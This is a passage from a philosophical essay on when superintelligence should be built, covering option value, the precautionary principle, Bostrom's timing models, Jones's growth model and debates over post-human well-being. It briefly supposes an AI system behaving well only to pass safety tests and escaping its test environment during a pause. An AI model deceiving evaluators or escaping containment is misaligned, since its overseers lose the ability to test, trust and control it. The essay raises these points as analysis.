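- Don't, because superintelligence should come first, since it could control the dangers of nanotechnology.

Bostrom sees no reason to think the sequence ends there. The verdict on superintelligence could change just as completely. He mentions that processes running inside an AI system might have moral status. If researchers found that such processes suffer, and that even an obedient superintelligence would run vast numbers of them, the value of the good case in the table might fall from +100 to −50. Never building would then be better in both cases, even if the probabilities stayed the same.

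Bostrom's view of when AI should arrive depends on whose interests he counts. In the 2014 talk, which was mostly about long-term utilitarian aims, he guessed that AI should arrive a little later than it otherwise would. His 2026 paper on timing considers only people now alive and favours developing superintelligence reasonably soon.

As partial remedies, he suggests that people look for missing considerations and change their estimates by less than each new argument seems to warrant, because another may follow. He also advises against acting hastily in ways that can't be undone. This caution is useful even to someone who has no idea what the next crucial consideration will be, but it usually means giving something up.

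### What waiting is worth

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed when that cost is justified. They considered a natural area that people could develop or preserve. If people preserve it, they can still develop it later, but if they develop it, they can't get the wilderness back. When they expect to learn more about the area's value, preserving it has an extra worth, called option value, because it keeps the other choice open. This holds even for someone who isn't averse to risk.

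So far, waiting has revealed the truth about superintelligence. Here is how its value changes if it reveals less, still with a 0.2 probability of the bad case:

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Build now | 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 | 20 |
| Wait and learn the truth | 0.8 × 100 − 5 | 75 |
| Wait for a test that catches half the bad cases | 0.8 × 100 − 0.1 × 300 − 5 | 45 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then build | 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 − 5 | 15 |

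If a test never gives a false alarm, it needs to catch only a little more than one bad case in twelve to justify the wait. If the test that catches half the bad cases also stops a third of the good ones, waiting is worth only about 18, and building now is slightly better. If each year of delay subtracts 5 from the value of waiting, even a perfect test isn't worth a wait of more than 12 years.

The case for delay therefore depends on whether people can learn anything before they build that could change their decision. Suppose research could only move the probability of the bad case from 20 per cent to either 16 or 24 per cent. People choosing between building and never building would build in either case, so the research wouldn't help them choose. A test also wouldn't help if developers would go ahead whatever the result.

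If Roden is right that we can learn what matters most about post-humans only once they exist, we can't use a delay to find out whether their lives would be good. But a delay could still help with alignment, because researchers can study deception and loss of control in weaker systems. Supporters of a delay therefore need to say which question they expect to answer, how, and by when.

### Precaution on both sides

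The precautionary principle is the best-known attempt to turn caution into policy. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares two of its many versions. Under the weak version, from the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Applied to superintelligence, this supports cost-effective safeguards even if nobody has proved the danger, but it doesn't settle whether to build. The strong version, from a 1998 conference at Wingspread, adds that precautions *should* be taken and that the people proposing an activity must bear the burden of proof. This favours waiting until developers can show that building is safe, and never building if they can't.

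In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) objects, much as Roden does, that the strong version of the principle is paralysing because it forbids inaction as well as action. Never building superintelligence also has risks, so the strong version would forbid both building it and not building it. Sunstein has also called the weak version trivial because everyone already accepts it. But regulators ignored early warnings about asbestos because the harm had not been proven, so even the weak version can make a difference.

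Sachs replies in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* that the strong version shifts the burden of proof without requiring anyone to eliminate all risk or ignore trade-offs. Other defenders say that it applies only to severe dangers, and that the dangers of acting and not acting are seldom equal. These arguments work well for a chemical that industry could replace, but less well for superintelligence, where both choices might end in catastrophe. If never building could also end at −300, maximin would no longer favour that choice.

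Precaution therefore requires comparing the risks of delaying superintelligence with the risks of proceeding. Suppose that dangers other than AI carry a 0.1 per cent chance of existential catastrophe each year, and that superintelligence would remove them. A ten-year delay would then add about one percentage point of risk. Judged by existential risk alone, the delay would be worthwhile if it made superintelligence safer by more than one percentage point, but not if developers learned nothing in that time. The deaths during those ten years would also count against delay.

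A society that decides not to build superintelligence this year can decide to build it next year, but one that has built it may never get another choice. This is a reason to delay, but a much weaker reason for a permanent ban, especially one that later generations couldn't repeal.

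## What does weighing lives gained against the risk of extinction show?

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom calculates how long people now alive should want to wait for superintelligence if they care only about the length and quality of their own lives.

### Where the 97 per cent comes from

Bostrom assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. He also assumes that if superintelligence goes well, rejuvenation medicine will keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent. Someone who faces that risk every year can expect to live about 1,400 years (1/0.0007).

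Let *x* be the probability that launching superintelligence kills everyone at once. Launching now gives each person (1 − *x*) × 1,400 expected years, and never launching gives 40. Launching therefore raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which means *x* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

The general version also allows for the quality of life. Let *m*₀ be the yearly risk of death without superintelligence and *m*₁ the risk after a successful launch. Let *q*₀ and *q*₁ be the value of a year of life before and after. At a constant yearly risk *m*, life expectancy is 1/*m*, so never launching is worth *q*₀/*m*₀ and launching is worth (1 − *x*)*q*₁/*m*₁. Launching is better if

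*x* < 1 − (*q*₀*m*₁)/(*q*₁*m*₀).

Suppose superintelligence gave people only 60 years instead of 40, with no change in quality. The threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33 per cent. If life also became twice as good, the threshold would rise to about 67 per cent.

These thresholds are for the probability of extinction. Bostrom adds that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, so the tolerable probability of misalignment could be higher, plausibly even 100 per cent. But the thresholds assume that everyone gets the new medicine. If only one person in a hundred got it, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 53.6 years, and the threshold would fall from 97 to about 25 per cent.

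### How long to wait

Few people think the choice is between launching today and never launching. In Bostrom's next model, the risk starts at *p*₀ and safety research reduces it by a fraction *g* each year. Writing *r* for −ln(1 − *g*), the expected years of life from a launch at time *t* are

*E*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*)(1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*))/*m*₁.

The first term counts the years people live before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of still being alive by the chance that the launch succeeds and by the life expectancy that follows. *E* is highest at

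*t*\* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or at once if this is negative. With a 20 per cent risk that falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is about eight months. With a 50 per cent risk it is 9.4 years. In both cases the launch comes when the risk has fallen to about 19 per cent. Another year of research would then remove just under two percentage points of risk, and about 2 per cent of people would die that year who would have survived the launch.

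Both very fast and very slow safety research favour an early launch. With an initial risk of 50 per cent, the best wait is 1.7 years if research removes 90 per cent of the remaining risk each year, because most of the risk is soon gone. If research removes only 1 per cent a year, launching at once is best, because people would die before the research made much difference.

This simple version overstates how many people would die during a short wait. A constant death rate of 1 in 40 means that about 200 million people die in the first year. The paper's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.8 per cent of the population. This rate is lower because most people's deaths are decades away. With 0.8 per cent in the formula, the best wait at a 20 per cent risk rises from eight months to about 11 years. That is somewhat too long, since the people now alive will die at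 a higher rate as they age, but the difference shows how much the shortest waits depend on the simplified death rate.

### Discounting, quality and risk aversion

Bostrom then adds three refinements, one at a time. Each row of this table keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Version of the model | 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 10% a year | 80% risk, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
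| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years | 14.3 years |
| Later years count for less (3% a year) | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 75.8 years |
| Life after launch is twice as good | launch at once | 6.7 years | 27.1 years |
| Each extra year adds less than the last | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 31.7 years |

Discounting means caring less about a year of life because it comes later. At 3 per cent a year, 1,400 expected years are worth about 33 present ones, while 40 are worth about 18. The highest extinction risk at which launching now beats never launching therefore drops from 97 to 44 per cent. A better life after launch raises that limit. If life after launch is good enough, discounting becomes a reason to launch sooner, because an impatient person wants the improvement sooner.

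The last row adds a kind of risk aversion. Bostrom points out that few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining lifespan or die immediately. Using estimates from health economics, he makes the value of a life proportional to its length raised to the power 0.74, so twice the years are worth about 1.7 times as much. By itself, this formula still implies that someone with 40 years left would accept a coin toss between dying immediately and living a little over 100 more years. Many people would surely refuse, and for them the waits in the last row are too short.

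The risk remaining at the best launch date is often large. In the last version, if the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, people would launch with a 20.6 per cent chance of killing everyone.

### Hurry, then pause

Safety research probably won't progress at a steady rate. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" once AGI exists, because researchers can then examine the system itself and get its help. In one of his eight scenarios, AGI is available now, and research reduces the risk at a rate of 70 per cent a year for 0.3 years, 25 per cent for the next year, 5 per cent for five more years and 2 per cent after that. The best pause before deployment is 0.3 years if the initial risk is 5 per cent, 1.3 years if it is 20 or 50 per cent, and 6.3 years if it is 80 per cent or more. Each pause ends when the assumed rate of progress drops, so these lengths depend largely on guesses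 about how research will go.

In another scenario, AGI would normally arrive in five years, but developers can bring it forward. At a 20 per cent initial risk, the best plan, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to build AGI immediately, pause for 1.3 years and launch 3.7 years before AGI would otherwise have existed.

The strategy depends on the system being safe to study. In the model, a catastrophe can happen only at launch, but a system that escaped from its test environment could cause one during the pause. Bostrom says that any lead a developer has is a matter of months, so a pause of more than a year would probably also require its rivals to stop.

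The best length of pause also depends on ordinary death rates. If new medicine lowered them to the post-AGI level during the pause, the best pause at a 50 per cent risk would lengthen from 1.3 to 6.3 years. If AI-designed weapons or other dangers doubled the death rate, the best pause at a 20 per cent risk would shorten from 1.3 years to about six and a half months. One reader complained that the paper never estimates how likely the new medicine is without superintelligence, although it could change the answer a lot. Bostrom replied under his online post that progress on longevity has been slow, but that weaker AI might speed it up, which is another reason for any pause to come late.

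### What safety tests add

In the models so far, the decision-maker knows the risk. Bostrom's last model instead starts with seven equally likely values for it, from 1 to 99 per cent. Researchers run a test each time they have reduced the risk by another fifth, and a system whose current risk is *r* fails with probability *r*. A system with a 10 per cent risk passes 90 per cent of the time and one with a 20 per cent risk passes 80 per cent of the time, so a single pass hardly helps to tell them apart, though repeated failures do identify a very dangerous system.

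If systems can be tested before launch, the best plan is to base the launch date on the results instead of fixing it in advance. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 1.5 to about 3 years and cuts the average risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 per cent. In another, the risk rises slightly but the wait falls from 6.3 to 4.2 years, because people can launch once a system looks safe enough. Testing improves the plan in all eight scenarios, but never by more than 4 per cent. Bostrom assumes, however, that a system can't deliberately behave well just to pass the tests.

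### Whose years count most?

The best launch date differs from person to person. An 85-year-old may die during a ten-year delay that a healthy 20-year-old would easily survive. Someone who is poor or in pain also has more to gain from a transformed world. Many theories of social policy give extra weight to benefits for the worst off. Bostrom argues that this view, called prioritarianism, favours an earlier launch.

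One objection is that a person who reaches about 70 has had a full life, and that further years add little. The young would then have the most to lose, and the best date would move later. Bostrom thinks this view confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

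That study is good evidence that old people value more life, but it weakens another part of his argument. Patients who would give up so little for excellent health seem to think their present lives are nearly as good as healthy ones, so they may have much more to lose from a gamble than an outsider would think.

### The paper's own limits

Bostrom says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. It assumes that someone could choose when superintelligence arrives, but developers and governments want different things and nobody controls them all. A pause could also backfire. If it came too early, people might refuse a later and more useful one. It could drive research to less careful countries or into military programmes. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, AI might advance explosively when it ended. A short moratorium could become a permanent ban.

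He is most favourable to a pause by the leading developer alone, since it would end when a competitor catches up. An international ban would last longer and could stop developers from moving elsewhere, but enforcing it might require powers that threaten freedom. He gives no probabilities for these possibilities or for the benefits he concedes, such as more money for safety research.

### When future people count

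Bostrom reached a very different conclusion in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) by considering all the people who might ever live. Every year of delay in settling other galaxies loses an enormous number of possible lives, but extinction loses all of them. If the future would otherwise last a billion years, a delay of 10 million years loses one hundredth of it, which is about the same as the expected loss from raising the risk of extinction by one percentage point. He concluded that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. He also recognized that someone who cares only about existing people has more reason to hurry.

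Delay is still risky on the impersonal view, because something else might destroy humanity first. Binder weighs that danger against the risk from superintelligence in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021). Suppose other dangers carry a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction each year, and safety research removes a tenth of the remaining AI risk each year. Waiting is worthwhile until the AI risk falls to about 1 per cent, when another year of research would remove only as much risk as the other dangers add. Starting from 20 per cent, that takes about 29 years, compared with eight months in Bostrom's simplest timing model. If research is slower, people should launch at a higher risk, and Binder was surprised by how easily accepting a risk of a few per cent could be rational for humanity.

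The answer changes even if people adopt the impersonal view only in part. A commenter under Bostrom's posting reran the simplest timing model for people willing to give up 10 per cent of their life expectancy for future generations. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, they would wait 11 years instead of eight months. Their life expectancy would drop from 1,120 to 1,008 years, and the risk at launch from about 19 to 6 per cent. Near the date that maximises life expectancy, waiting longer reduces it only slightly, so a modest concern for descendants justifies a much longer delay.

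Some impersonal arguments favour speed. As Bostrom summarizes it, Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2020) suggests that humanity can already build very dangerous technologies but isn't yet rich enough to spend heavily on safety. Faster growth could shorten that period and improve the odds of long-term survival, even if it made the next few years more dangerous.

### Is greater wealth worth the risk?

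In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones studies the same trade-off in terms of economic growth. In his model, AI makes people richer but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction, and a planner who wants to maximize total well-being decides how long to keep using it.

Let *g* now be the yearly growth in consumption from AI and *δ* the yearly risk of extinction. Let *v* be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Another year of AI adds *g* to consumption and risks losing *v* with probability *δ*, so the planner should stop when

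*v* = *g*/*δ*.

With 10 per cent growth and a 1 per cent risk, that happens when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption. Suppose it is worth six today. As people grow richer, *v* rises, because another purchase matters less to them and staying alive matters more. How fast it rises depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value:

- If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, the planner runs AI for 40 years. Consumption grows about 55-fold, and the total risk of extinction reaches 33 per cent.
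- If each doubling adds half as much as the one before, the planner stops after about four and a half years. Consumption has grown by 57 per cent, and the total risk is about 4 per cent.

Economists disagree about which assumption is closer to the truth, and nobody has observed people 55 times as rich as today's Americans. So we can't use the model to decide how much risk to accept for the sake of wealth until we know how much good such wealth would do.

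Bostrom notes that Jones's planner would accept a much higher total risk if AI also helped people live longer. Extra consumption is worth less as people get richer, but a life saved by medicine can directly offset a life put at risk by AI. The case for accepting a very high risk therefore depends mainly on the promise of longer life.

Houlden (2024) extends the model by letting the economy grow without AI and letting people make AI safer during a pause. Both changes should favour caution, since people who wait still get richer and face less danger afterwards. Jones's follow-up, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), estimates the value of safety. American estimates often value preventing one death at about $10 million, so removing a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's economic output per head. Jones finds that spending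 over 1 per cent of national income each year on reducing AI risk can be justified even if future generations are given no weight. Effective safety spending would thus be worthwhile on the same person-affecting view that Bostrom uses to argue for speed.

### A patient who is also everyone else

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls Bostrom's policy recommendations reckless. He objects that Bostrom's paper counts only existing people, and that its disclaimers are a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom argue for speed and then say he was only exploring one moral view. Häggström also complains that the paper never mentions consent.

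In reply to similar criticism under his post, Bostrom says that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He says it might be one part of a more complicated view, and that philosophers often examine such parts separately. This is a fair defence of the calculation, but a weaker one of sentences that don't mention that they assume the person-affecting view, such as the one in the conclusion that calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" for developing superintelligence.

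The surgery analogy fits each individual, since everyone now alive will otherwise die. But when an ordinary operation fails, the patient's children live on. Humanity as a whole is not terminally ill in the same way, so Russian roulette is a closer comparison for it. Another commenter points out that, by Bostrom's reasoning, every earlier generation should have risked everything on a slim chance of immortality. If they had, we would probably not be here.

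How much people care about future generations is partly an empirical question. Bostrom notes that governments spend far more on present citizens than on people centuries away. His critics answer that governments do plan for nuclear waste and climate change, and that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if there are none. Another commenter cites a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people did not judge extinction to be uniquely bad when asked without further explanation, but many more did when asked to imagine a very good long-term future. These attitudes seem too unstable to justify giving future generations no weight.

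### Wishes that outlast a life

Counting years of life also leaves out much of what existing people want for themselves and others. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, commented that people want their children to be happy, want the world to continue, and want to live in a world they understand. Häggström suspects that most people would refuse even a 1 per cent risk of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000.

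Bostrom answers in the paper that grandparents may want to wait for their grandchildren's sake, but grandchildren may want to hurry for their grandparents' sake, and the two might roughly cancel. This is reasonable when the question is who gains from an earlier date. It doesn't cover the wish that somebody should carry on after us, because extinction would defeat that wish for old and young alike. Bostrom agrees that people have such wishes and assigns them to the analysis of existential risk that he left for later. He also suggests that AI could help us understand the world by explaining things better or by improving our minds.

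### Killing most people so that a few live longer

In a footnote, Bostrom says that the probability of extinction can be read more generally as the expected share of people who die. One commenter used this to construct a test case. Suppose a launch were certain to kill 96 per cent of people and give the other 4 per cent 1,400 years each. The average would be 56 years, above the 40 needed to pass the simplest test. A launch with a 96 per cent chance of killing everyone and a 4 per cent chance of giving everyone 1,400 years would pass too. The first launch is monstrous, and the second must be worse, since anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should prefer that some people survive to rebuild.

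Bostrom replied that the simplest model shows only the conditions under which life expectancy rises, and that it would be very misleading to say the model makes a 97 per cent risk "acceptable". He added that deliberately killing a random group may be wrong in a way that allowing technology to advance is not, and that some people object to outcomes in which a few fare much better than the rest.

Killing people is different from imposing a risk on them. We let governments build roads on which some people will die, but we don't let them shoot the same number of people. Still, a developer who launches a system while expecting it to kill everyone is doing much more than failing to prevent an accident. The reply about inequality is less convincing, because it would be odd to prefer that everyone die so that nobody does better than anyone else. The case doesn't refute the arithmetic, but it gives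 us a strong reason not to treat average life expectancy as a sufficient test.

### More of the same life?

Bostrom's formula also treats life after superintelligence as a longer and perhaps better version of the life people have now. It uses a single number, *q*₁, to represent everything strange about that life. Paul and Roden doubt that we can know such a number beforehand.

If life after launch is clearly good, exactly how good it is hardly affects the highest acceptable risk of extinction. If a year after launch were only half as good as a year now, that threshold would still be about 94 per cent, and if it were a thousand times better, the threshold would rise only to nearly 100. Whether life after launch is worth living at all matters much more. A superintelligence that can keep people alive for 1,400 years can also keep them alive in misery, and one commenter thinks this likely if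 a few powerful people control it. The models can't account for that danger because they treat death as the worst result.

The result also depends on whether someone more than 1,300 years old is still the person whose interests the calculation is meant to serve. If people change so much that only the next 100 years count as theirs, the threshold falls from 97 to roughly 60 per cent. Bostrom could reply that a woman of 80 differs greatly from the girl she was at 10, yet we still think the girl had a reason to want those years. He also assumes no change more radical than restored youth, and leaves out uploading. This makes his calculation more secure for modestly altered humans, but of little use for judging the case of minds that have rebuilt themselves.

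The models leave out any beings who replace us. If AI systems killed every human and then built a flourishing civilization, the models would assign that future a value of zero, the same as an empty universe.

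## By what standard could a post-human future be called good?

To tell a flourishing machine civilization from an empty universe, we need a standard that also applies to beings unlike us.

We can test such standards on a future in which a trillion digital minds each live through the same pleasant afternoon over and over. They are content and want nothing they don't have, but their lives contain no art, love or variety. In this future, humans died out peacefully some time before, so we have only these minds to judge.

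### Three theories of well-being

Philosophers have three main theories of what makes a life go well for whoever lives it. According to hedonism, only pleasant and unpleasant experiences count. On the preference-satisfaction theory, a life goes well if the one living it gets what they want. Objective list theories also count goods such as knowledge, friendship and beauty.

Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, point out that these theories mostly give the same advice today, because money, education and health help people on all three counts. The theories could disagree sharply about minds that engineers design from scratch:

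| Future | Hedonism | Satisfied preferences | Objective list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contented minds with no art, love or variety | Good, if they can feel | Good | Poor |
| Minds that get everything they want but feel nothing | No value | Good | Depends on what they achieve |
| Artists and scholars with close friends, who suffer often and rarely get what they want | Perhaps bad | Poor | Good in many ways |

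A hedonist could call the first future good and still think it a great waste, because contentment is a mild pleasure and the same computers might be able to run ecstatic minds instead.

The preference theory has a different problem, which is that engineers can satisfy a mind either by giving it what it wants or by making it want what it already has, and the second is usually easier. Under this theory, a mind that wanted only to count to ten would have a very good life. Defenders can reply that only the preferences a mind would keep after careful reflection count. But engineers might also be able to design minds that would keep trivial preferences even after such reflection.

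On an objective list theory, the contented minds lack almost everything that makes a life good, but most lists include pleasure, so their lives may still have some value. It is hard to say what belongs on the list, because friendship matters to humans, who evolved to live in groups, but a mind built to live alone may be no worse off without it.

All three theories measure how well a single life goes, so none of them counts variety between lives. If the trillion minds are exact copies, their total well-being is the same as that of a trillion different minds whose lives go equally well. Some philosophers therefore treat diversity of experience as a separate good, in which case the last billion copies of the same experience may add very little value.

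### Does it matter how many there are?

People who agree on how good each life is can still disagree on how good the whole population is. Suppose one population is made up of contented minds, each with a lifetime well-being of 2, and another is made up of 10 billion minds with rich and varied lives worth 100 each. On this scale, a life at 0 is neither good nor bad for the one who lives it.

- On the total view, we add up everyone's well-being. The contented minds score 2 trillion and the others 1 trillion, so the contented minds are the better population.
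- On a critical-level view, a life makes the world better only by the amount its well-being exceeds some positive level. If that level is 5, the contented minds score 1 trillion × (2 − 5) = −3 trillion, which is worse than an empty universe. The others score 950 billion.
- On a variable-value view, both the total and the average count. If the average counts for more in very large populations, the smaller population wins easily.

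The person-affecting view gives yet another answer. Nobody now alive becomes one of these minds, so their happiness is no reason to create them.

Digital minds also make it harder to say what counts as one life. Suppose a company can run one mind for a very long time, with a lifetime well-being of 1,000, or start a thousand separate minds and shut each down once its lifetime well-being reaches 1. The total view ranks these options equally because both add up to 1,000. With a critical level of 5, which is subtracted from the well-being of each life, the first scores 995 and the second −4,000.

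### Bostrom's case for greater capacities

Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, avoids some of these puzzles by starting with lives we already know to be good and asking what would improve them. He calls a being post-human if its capacity for healthy life, thought or emotion greatly exceeds what any present human could reach without new technology. Someone who was fit and active at 170 would be post-human by this definition even if they still lived in human society, whereas Roden's test requires independence from it.

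Bostrom argues that some possible post-human lives would be very good, and that becoming post-human could be good for most people now alive. He leaves aside whether anyone can become post-human safely and how it would affect society.

Bostrom's main argument is that people already value these capacities. They pay for medicine and education, and many try to become calmer or kinder. People who have a lot of some ability often seem especially keen to have more. A gifted musician is likely to practise more than someone with no ear for music. Such people know best what the ability is worth, so we have some reason to trust them, and it would be odd if further gains stopped being valuable exactly where the present human range ends. He therefore calls his position a "conservative extension" of traditional values.

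People's views on long life are harder to interpret. In one survey Bostrom cites, only 27 per cent said they would like to live to 100 or older, but 64 per cent said yes when asked whether living that long would be worth a careful diet, regular exercise and no alcohol. Bostrom suspects that people treated the second question more like a real choice, and took the first as a chance to show that they had come to terms with death.

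The argument from better judges is reasonable for modest improvements but weaker for large ones. Bostrom admits that talented people may have developed their talent because they already wanted it so much. And a great musician can't tell us what it would be like to have a mind that finds Mozart trivial. For changes that large, Bostrom compares us to a tribe that has always lived in a deep, narrow valley. When a sage climbs the ridge and sees plains, forests and the sea, the tribe has good reason to think that so much land contains something valuable. Similarly, the range of possible post-human lives is so much wider than the range of human ones that it probably includes some very good lives. This is persuasive, but the unexplored land may also contain some terrible places, and the analogy doesn't help us avoid them.

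A life can be good even if acquiring it would not be good for you. Bostrom imagines Joe Bloggs turning into the composer Joseph Haydn. Haydn's life may be better, but Bloggs would lose all his memories and goals, so it seems more accurate to say that Haydn had replaced him. Bostrom thinks enhancement can avoid replacing the person if the changes are gradual, people choose each step, and they keep their memories and many of their relationships. He compares the change to growing up.

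### Agar's case for staying human

The philosopher Nicholas Agar thinks Bostrom has overlooked how much of what we value depends on being human. Agar accepts moderate enhancement, up to about the level of the most gifted people, but in *Humanity's End* (2010) he rejects anything far beyond it. He calls his position species relativism, which is roughly the view that members of one species can rightly value experiences and ways of life that have no value for members of another. In *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles*, he says there is nothing objectively inferior about being post-human, or about being a chimpanzee. But given what he values, he thinks becoming either would be against his interests.

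Agar fears that radical enhancement would cut us off from the people and activities that give our lives meaning. He describes Johnny, a ten-year-old who loves model aeroplanes and a girl named Mandy but will probably have lost interest in both by the time he is 40. An adult whose intelligence grew by as much again might similarly lose interest in a marriage or a cause. Agar also worries that enhanced children would find their parents hopelessly simple. He thinks we care about athletes because we can imagine being in their place, which is why people still find Kasparov more interesting than Deep Blue.

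One objection is that if outgrowing our interests is so bad, a child should perhaps take a pill that keeps him ten years old for ever. Agar answers that children know early on that childhood is a stage on the way to something else, whereas adults don't see adulthood that way. This difference is real, but it may exist only because nobody has yet been able to go beyond adulthood. If people routinely became post-human, adults might see adulthood as a stage too.

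Bronstein (2010), in *Book review*, sides with Agar in doubting that post-humans would keep our pleasures. Bostrom expects that people with greater minds could still enjoy simple things, as lovers of difficult music still enjoy folk songs. Bronstein points out that chimpanzees enjoy picking lice out of each other's hair, but few humans take much joy in it.

Blackford (2021), in *Destiny and Desire*, doubts that species matters much to whether a post-human future is good. Agar defines a species by who can breed with whom, but people who lived for centuries could still have children with people who didn't, and so could still be human by that definition. Most of Agar's worries, such as losing interest in the people we love, could come true while everyone remained biologically human. Blackford also thinks that humans share too few values to support a detailed standard, and that the shared ones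 may include a wish to escape human limits. In *Hughes, Bostrom Respond to Agar in Hastings Center Report*, Bostrom says that having the chance to become post-human may itself be a human value. Hughes, a sociologist who favours enhancement, would still rule out post-humans with no fellow-feeling for others.

We can keep part of Agar's argument without the claims about species. In *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias*, Davies examines it as a kind of evaluative conservatism, the idea that we should give some preference to the good things we already have, even when a change promises great benefits. Most people, for example, wouldn't exchange their friends for slightly better ones. This preference is a good reason to want a substantial gain before giving up a life we love, but it can't show that no gain would be large enough.

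Bostrom and Agar both judge enhancement by what people value now, so they disagree less than they seem to. Neither offers much guidance about beings who were never human. Agar grants that children born into a post-human society wouldn't lose a human life they had valued, and the same is true of a digital mind built from scratch.

### Survival and flourishing

Someone could accept Bostrom's argument that post-human lives can be very good and still expect most post-human futures to be disappointing. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, separates two ways to improve the future. One is to raise the probability of *surviving*, which means avoiding extinction, a takeover by misaligned AI and similar catastrophes this century. The other is to improve *flourishing*, the expected value of the future if we do survive, as a percentage of the best feasible future. (Moorhouse and MacAskill define that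 as the future we would get if things went better than in 99.99 per cent of the possibilities.)

MacAskill claims that raising flourishing from 10 to 12.5 per cent would be as good as removing all risk of not surviving. The claim assumes an 80 per cent chance of survival:

- As things stand: 0.8 × 10% = 8% of the best feasible value.
- With no risk of catastrophe: 1 × 10% = 10%.
- With better flourishing: 0.8 × 12.5% = 10%.

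The arithmetic is right. If the chance of survival were 90 per cent, raising flourishing to 11.1 per cent would be enough, but if it were 50 per cent, flourishing would have to reach 20 per cent.

These figures compare the benefits of success and leave out how hard it would be to achieve. MacAskill regards this as the best argument against his position, because it's unclear how much anyone can now do to improve flourishing. He also accepts that our special obligations to people now alive generally favour survival. The argument also works only if expected flourishing after survival is low. If we could already expect 90 per cent of the best feasible value, nobody could raise it by another quarter.

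### Why so little of the possible value?

MacAskill's estimate of flourishing is below 10 per cent, and *No Easy Eutopia* contains much of the reasoning behind it. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a future a eutopia if it achieves at least 90 per cent of the best feasible value, and mostly great if it achieves at least half. They describe a "common-sense utopia" in which 100 billion people live happily and freely, war has ended, nature has recovered, and animals and digital beings suffer very little. Many people would be delighted with this future, but Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that it could still miss most of the possible value. Its people might mistreat digital minds in subtle ways, ban the most valuable experiences as unnatural, or never settle other galaxies.

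Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest, as one explanation, that the value of a future may be the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. If five factors each reach 80 per cent of their maximum, their product is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent, whereas their average is 80 per cent. Moorhouse and MacAskill also let each factor take a random value between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future is then worth about 0.03, and only one in a thousand is worth more than about 0.48. Only about 1.5 per cent of futures reach even half of that 0.48.

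This version assumes that the factors are independent, but a society wise enough to get one right might get the others right too. If all five always rose and fell together, about 13 per cent of futures would be mostly great. Multiplying the factors is also a strong assumption, because it means that a future scoring zero on any one of them has no value. That's plausible for a world without any conscious beings, whatever its other merits, but much less plausible for a world of happy people who all have similar tastes.

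### Fussy and easygoing views

Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view *fussy* if it counts very few futures as mostly great, and *easygoing* if it counts many. They argue that most plausible views are fussy.

On some views, value increases in proportion to the resources put to good use. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value. Even a civilization that used every one of them might fall short, because the best uses of matter and energy may be far better than good ones.

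On other views, the value of the future has an upper limit, so a modest society might come close to it. But it then matters how we count bad things. Suppose *x* units of good things are worth *x*/(1 + *x*), which gets ever closer to 1, and the same formula gives the badness of bad things. Compare a large future that has 10 units of good and 1 of bad with a smaller one that has 5 units of good and no bad:

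| Method | Large future | Smaller future |
|---|---|---|
| Score good and bad separately, then subtract | 0.91 − 0.50 = 0.41 | 0.83 |
| Subtract bad from good first, then score | 9/10 = 0.90 | 0.83 |

The first method leads to a fussy view. If one star system's worth of good gets halfway to the upper limit, one star system's worth of bad does as much harm, even in a civilization that fills the reachable universe. The second method is easygoing but has a strange result. A million galaxies of good and a million galaxies of equal bad would cancel out, and adding one happy star system would then make the future mostly great.

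The case against easygoing views is much less intuitive once we consider what the percentages mean. Moorhouse and MacAskill measure value by comparing gambles. If common-sense utopia is worth less than 10 per cent of the best feasible future, then a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of that best future and a 90 per cent chance of extinction is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Most people would surely refuse that gamble, and their refusal is evidence for a more easygoing view. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that our intuitions about this are unreliable, because people who get what they want soon see how much better things could be. But people can see room for improvement without being willing to risk extinction for it.

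Moorhouse and MacAskill answer the easygoing liberal view that abundance and freedom are enough, whatever people do with them, by listing many things that could still go wrong. But each item on the list is a loss only on some moral views. Their method also requires that we can rank any two futures. Someone who thinks that a world of monks and a world of explorers are both very good, and that neither is better, cannot use their percentages.

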